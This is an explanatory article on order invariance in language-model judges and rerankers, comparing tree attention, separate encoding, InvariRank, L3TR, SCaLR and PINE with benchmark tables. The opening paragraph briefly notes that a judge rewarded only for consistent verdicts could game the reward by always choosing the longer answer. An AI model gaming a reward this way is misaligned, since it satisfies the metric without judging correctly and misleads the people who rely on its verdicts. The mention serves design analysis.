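Models that write out their reasoning can learn consistency through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good answers, but the result depends on what is rewarded. Suppose a judge compares the same two answers in both orders. If it gets a point for each correct verdict, always picking the first answer gets half the points, the same as tossing a coin would on average. If it gets a point only when both verdicts are correct, always picking the first answer gets nothing, while tossing a coin succeeds a quarter of the time. Rewarding only agreement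 between the verdicts would be a mistake, because a judge could get that reward by always choosing the longer answer.

Liu and colleagues cite Chu and colleagues (2026) as an example of reinforcement learning for consistency across orders. They also list J1, a judge trained with reinforcement learning by Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), among the models that learned from examples in several orders. Liu and colleagues did not test this kind of training because it requires a model that generates text, and decision models do not generate text. It is therefore unclear how it compares with OC-SFT or a change of design.

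### Why a design can guarantee invariance

A prompt can contain a question, several candidates and a final read-out token, whose state the model uses to score the candidates. Three rules make the scores independent of the candidates' order.

1. A candidate's tokens can draw on the question and on earlier tokens of the same candidate, but not on other candidates.
2. Every candidate starts at the same position index, directly after the question.
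3. The model scores every candidate with the same formula, and nothing in a candidate's text depends on its place in the list.

The first rule changes the attention mask, which determines which tokens each token can draw on. The second changes the position encoding. Suppose the question takes up positions 1 to 100 and three CVs have 50, 80 and 60 tokens. Normally the CVs would start at positions 101, 151 and 231, and reordering them would change their starting positions. Under the second rule, all three start at 101 and the read-out token is at 181, right after the longest CV, whatever the order.

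The proof goes layer by layer. Take token *i* of candidate *a*. In each layer, attention gives it the weighted sum

$$\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{question or } a,\; j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

where *v<sub>j</sub>* is the information from token *j* and *A<sub>ij</sub>* is its weight. Suppose the states of these tokens are the same for every order of the candidates when they enter the layer. The first rule ensures that the sum contains the same tokens in every order. The weights depend on the tokens' states and on the distances between them, and the second rule keeps the distances the same. The result is therefore the same too, and so is the token's state after the layer. Before the first layer, a token's state depends only on the token itself. The argument applies to the first layer, then the second, and so on to the last.

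The read-out token draws on the question and all the candidates. Reordering the candidates changes the order of the terms in its sum but not the total, just as 2 + 3 + 5 equals 5 + 2 + 3. Its state is therefore the same for every order, and by the third rule, so is each candidate's score.

A model that ignores order in theory can still be affected by it in practice, because rounding can make a computer's sum depend on the order of its terms. With the usual 16-bit numbers, Liu and colleagues found that their 1.7-billion-parameter tree-attention model gave different answers for at most 0.06% of pairs of orders on any dataset. With 32-bit numbers, its answers never changed.

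### What happens if one rule is missing

Bito, Ren and He (2026) present InvariRank, a film and book reranker, in *One Pass, Any Order*. It follows the first two rules and scores each item by the average log-probability of its words. They also tested each rule separately, with Llama-3.2-3B on lists of 25 films.

| Design | nDCG@5 | Kendall's tau between orders |
|---|---|---|
| Shared start position only | 24.7 | 0.54 |
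| Separate candidates only | 73.0 | 0.92 |
| Both | 72.6 | 0.99 |

Most of the improvement comes from keeping the candidates apart. Giving them all the same start position without separating them is harmful, probably because the model can no longer tell which words belong together. For example, the fifth words of all 25 descriptions have about the same position.

L3TR, Du and Liu's recruitment model, had the same problem. It combines restricted attention between CVs, shared start positions and random labels. Without restricted attention, its mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.84 to 0.63, below the 0.77 of a model with none of the three features.

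Letter labels break the third rule. If the first candidate is always "A", moving a candidate changes its text, and a model biased toward "A" will score that candidate differently. The Cornell team avoided this by putting identical markers around every option. If people need letters, a program can add them after the model has chosen.

### Tree attention and separate encoding

Tree attention follows all three rules. The question is the trunk, each option is a branch, and the model processes all the branches in a single call. Liu and colleagues compared it with separate encoding, which goes further by processing the question and each option in isolation, then measuring how well the results match. All the models in the table were trained from the same base model on the same data.

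| Design | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.9% | 57.5% |
| Tree attention, without retraining | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Tree attention, trained | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| Separate encoding | 60.5% | 60.5% |

Tree attention gives the largest improvement for the least computation. Adding it to the finished baseline model lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points, and training with it from the beginning did not lower accuracy at all. Each training step took about 20% longer. On MMLU-Pro, a typical question took 39 milliseconds instead of 36. Questions about long documents slowed down more, from 0.41 to 0.60 seconds, but still far less than with eight shuffles.

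The design also worked in a model with 4 billion parameters, whose average accuracy was 74.3% in every order. The best released model of similar size, d3-mini, had a higher average (78.9%), but its worst-case accuracy was 72.7%, not clearly different from 74.3%. The two models were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

Separate encoding fails because the model processes each option without access to the question. For example, one exam question asks which of several things does not belong in the family of electromagnetic waves. The correct answer is "sound", but a model using separate encoding chose "X-rays". Its encoding of "X-rays" mostly reflects the topic, which closely matches electromagnetic waves. The word "not" should reverse the choice, but it affects only the model's summary of the question. With tree attention, the model processes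 "X-rays" after the question, so its encoding of that option can already reflect the "not".

On 205 such negated questions, separate encoding got 44.4% right, compared with 68.0% for the baseline and 68.1% for tree attention. It trailed the baseline by 23.6 points on these questions, about twice the 11.3-point gap on all exam questions. Separate encoding also missed fine distinctions. Given the request "check if alarm is set for six am", it chose the category for setting an alarm instead of the one for asking about alarms.

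Separate encoding can still be useful for a fixed set of familiar categories. On BANKING77, which has 77 kinds of banking request, it scored 90.6%, compared with 88.9% for the baseline, though the model had trained on examples from the same dataset. A program can also process the categories once and reuse the results for every request. Tree attention doesn't allow this because its results for each option depend on the question.

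Tree attention is harder to use in some newer models. Linear attention layers, for instance, compress the preceding text into a running summary, so a simple mask can't hide one candidate from the next. Models with these layers need their own implementation of tree attention.

### What the model loses when candidates are apart

InvariRank scores each film from the user's history and the film's own description, so in effect it is a pointwise scorer that handles 25 films in one call. Its training loss compares films with each other, but the model can't compare them in use. The table compares InvariRank with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

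| Model and items | nDCG@10, ordinary | nDCG@10, InvariRank | Tau, ordinary | Tau, InvariRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, films | 84.9 | 81.7 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, books | 41.1 | 38.7 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Mistral 7B, films | 87.0 | 85.2 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Mistral 7B, books | 46.2 | 41.7 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

When Llama ranked films, two input orders gave opposite verdicts on about 17 of the 300 pairs after ordinary fine-tuning, and on about two with InvariRank. Exact invariance would give no opposite verdicts and a tau of 1. InvariRank's remaining reversals are likely due to rounding between films with nearly equal scores, although the paper doesn't examine this.

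InvariRank's quality was lower in every case, by 1.8 to 4.5 points. Bito and colleagues suggest that the missing comparisons may be the cause. The unusual attention mask could also have made training harder, though the Cornell team had no such difficulty with its tree attention.

Isolation has one advantage for long lists. InvariRank's score for a film doesn't depend on which other films are in the prompt, so a program can split 1,000 films into groups in any way and get the same ranking. A model that compares candidates can give different rankings for different groupings, even if it ignores the order of candidates within each prompt.

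Tree attention has an advantage over InvariRank because its read-out token draws on all the options. In the earlier task of finding the tool with the median fee, InvariRank would have the same problem as any pointwise scorer. A tree-attention model could in principle work out the median in the read-out token and then match it to the right tool. However, it must process each tool without access to the other tools' fees. Similarly, if two long CVs differ only in one certificate, the model processes each CV without any indication that the certificate deserves special attention.

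A model can answer many questions that sound comparative by scoring each option separately. To find the cheapest hotel, for example, it can give lower prices higher scores. In the Cornell test, tree attention got 67.6% right on 1,035 exam questions with words such as "most" or "largest", and the baseline got 66.5%.

A model has to compare candidates when a candidate's value depends on the rest of the list. An option such as "none of the above" has no meaning on its own. A shortlist of five news articles should not repeat a story, and two passages may answer a question only when combined. Putting the candidates in one prompt helped Frohmann and colleagues' models find passages that support an answer. It also helped them rank competing responses, but only on some datasets.

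### Letting the model compare candidates

Several designs reduce or remove order sensitivity while allowing more comparison between passages. *Self-Calibrated Listwise Reranking with Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes SCaLR, which processes each passage separately, starting each at the same position. It then adds one identifier per passage at the end of the prompt. Each identifier can attend to all the passages but not to the other identifiers, and the model uses it to compute that passage's score. During training, a second score based on each passage alone keeps the scores comparable between prompts.

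SCaLR averaged 56.8 on ten BEIR datasets, a slightly different selection from the one used for DebiasFirst. Ranking by the single-passage scores gave 55.3, so comparing passages added 1.5 points. When Ren and colleagues removed the step that keeps scores comparable across prompts, the average fell to 52.1. Scores that depend on the other passages in a prompt are only useful for ranking across several prompts if they are on the same scale.

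Reversing or shuffling the retriever's list lowered SCaLR's nDCG@10 by at most 1.0 point on each of four datasets, even though the model was trained only on lists in the retriever's order. The small changes have at least two possible causes. The identifiers appear in a sequence, which could favour some of them, and the input order determines which passages share a prompt.

L3TR passes information between CVs through ten special tokens at the start of each CV, one of which is a learned summary token. These ten tokens can attend to the rest of the prompt, while the CV's other tokens can attend to the job posting and their own CV but not to other CVs. The summary token should help the model distinguish between applicants with less computation than comparing every word of every CV.

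Du and Liu trained L3TR on lists of four CVs and tested it on lists of 15. It ranked the matching CV first 79.5% of the time, compared with 70.5% for both a pointwise model and an ordinary listwise model, each fine-tuned from the same base. With shuffled labels, L3TR's mean reciprocal rank varied by 0.014 between the best and worst positions, compared with 0.21 for the ordinary listwise model. Putting promising CVs first raised the ordinary listwise model's score from 0.768 to 0.805 but left L3TR's almost unchanged. L3TR was still slightly biased toward some letter labels.

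PINE preserves the most comparison between documents, and it works on an existing model without retraining. It lets every document in the prompt draw on every other, including later ones. The documents still need positions, so for each document, PINE calculates how important the others are to it and assigns their positions by importance. For a document about a film's director, one about the film might have high importance and one about an unrelated city low importance. The importance scores depend on content, so the positions are the same whatever order the documents arrive in. PINE's developers prove that the result is order-invariant.

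This approach takes extra work because each document needs its own ordering of all the others. It also gives the model an unfamiliar input, since a model trained with causal attention has never had to process later documents together with earlier ones. *RoToR* (Yoon, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) uses one global ordering, arranged in a circle, to try to stay closer to what the model learned in training.

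Set-LLM, a 2025 design by Egressy and Stühmer, uses fine-tuning to handle unfamiliar input. Liu and colleagues group it with tree attention because both use a special attention mask and shared positions. They did not test Set-LLM, PINE or RoToR, so there is no direct evidence of which design performs best on the same task.

| Design | What a candidate's tokens can draw on | Where comparison can happen | Exactly order-invariant? |
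|---|---|---|---|
| Separate encoding | The candidate only | Nowhere | Yes |
| InvariRank | The user's history and the candidate | Nowhere | Yes |
| Tree attention | The question and the candidate | In the read-out token | Yes |
| SCaLR | The query and the candidate | In the identifiers | Nearly |
| L3TR | The job posting and the candidate, plus other CVs for ten tokens | In the special tokens | Nearly |
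| PINE | All candidates | Throughout the model | Yes |

A model can be trained or built so that order does not matter, except for differences caused by rounding. Tree attention is the natural first choice for most exam questions, requests and relevance judgments. PINE or special tokens are worth the extra complexity when candidates must complement or exclude each other.

### Consistent but still wrong

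Order invariance, like averaging over shuffles, does not change the model's underlying judgment of each candidate. On MMLU-Pro, the trained tree-attention model answered 37.9% of questions correctly regardless of order, so it got the other 62.1% wrong in every order.

An order-invariant model's errors are harder to notice. If an ordinary model changes its answer after the options are shuffled, a program can treat the change as a warning and send the question to a person. An invariant model gives the same answer in every order, so the program has to rely on the model's probabilities or compare its answer with another model's.

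A model that ignores order can still have other biases. A recruiter's model that favours men's names will do so wherever their CVs appear. A seller can no longer gain by moving a product up the list, but can still rewrite its description to influence the model. The surrounding software can also reintroduce position bias, for example by keeping whichever candidate came first when two have equal scores.

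Invariance can also make outcomes less equal. Suppose five weather services return the same forecast, and a model scores one slightly higher because of its description. If the model has a strong position bias and the services are listed in random order, each gets a share of the calls. An order-invariant model that always picks the highest score sends every call to the same service. Sharing calls between equivalent tools would then require a deliberate rule in the registry, such as choosing at random among tools with nearly equal scores.
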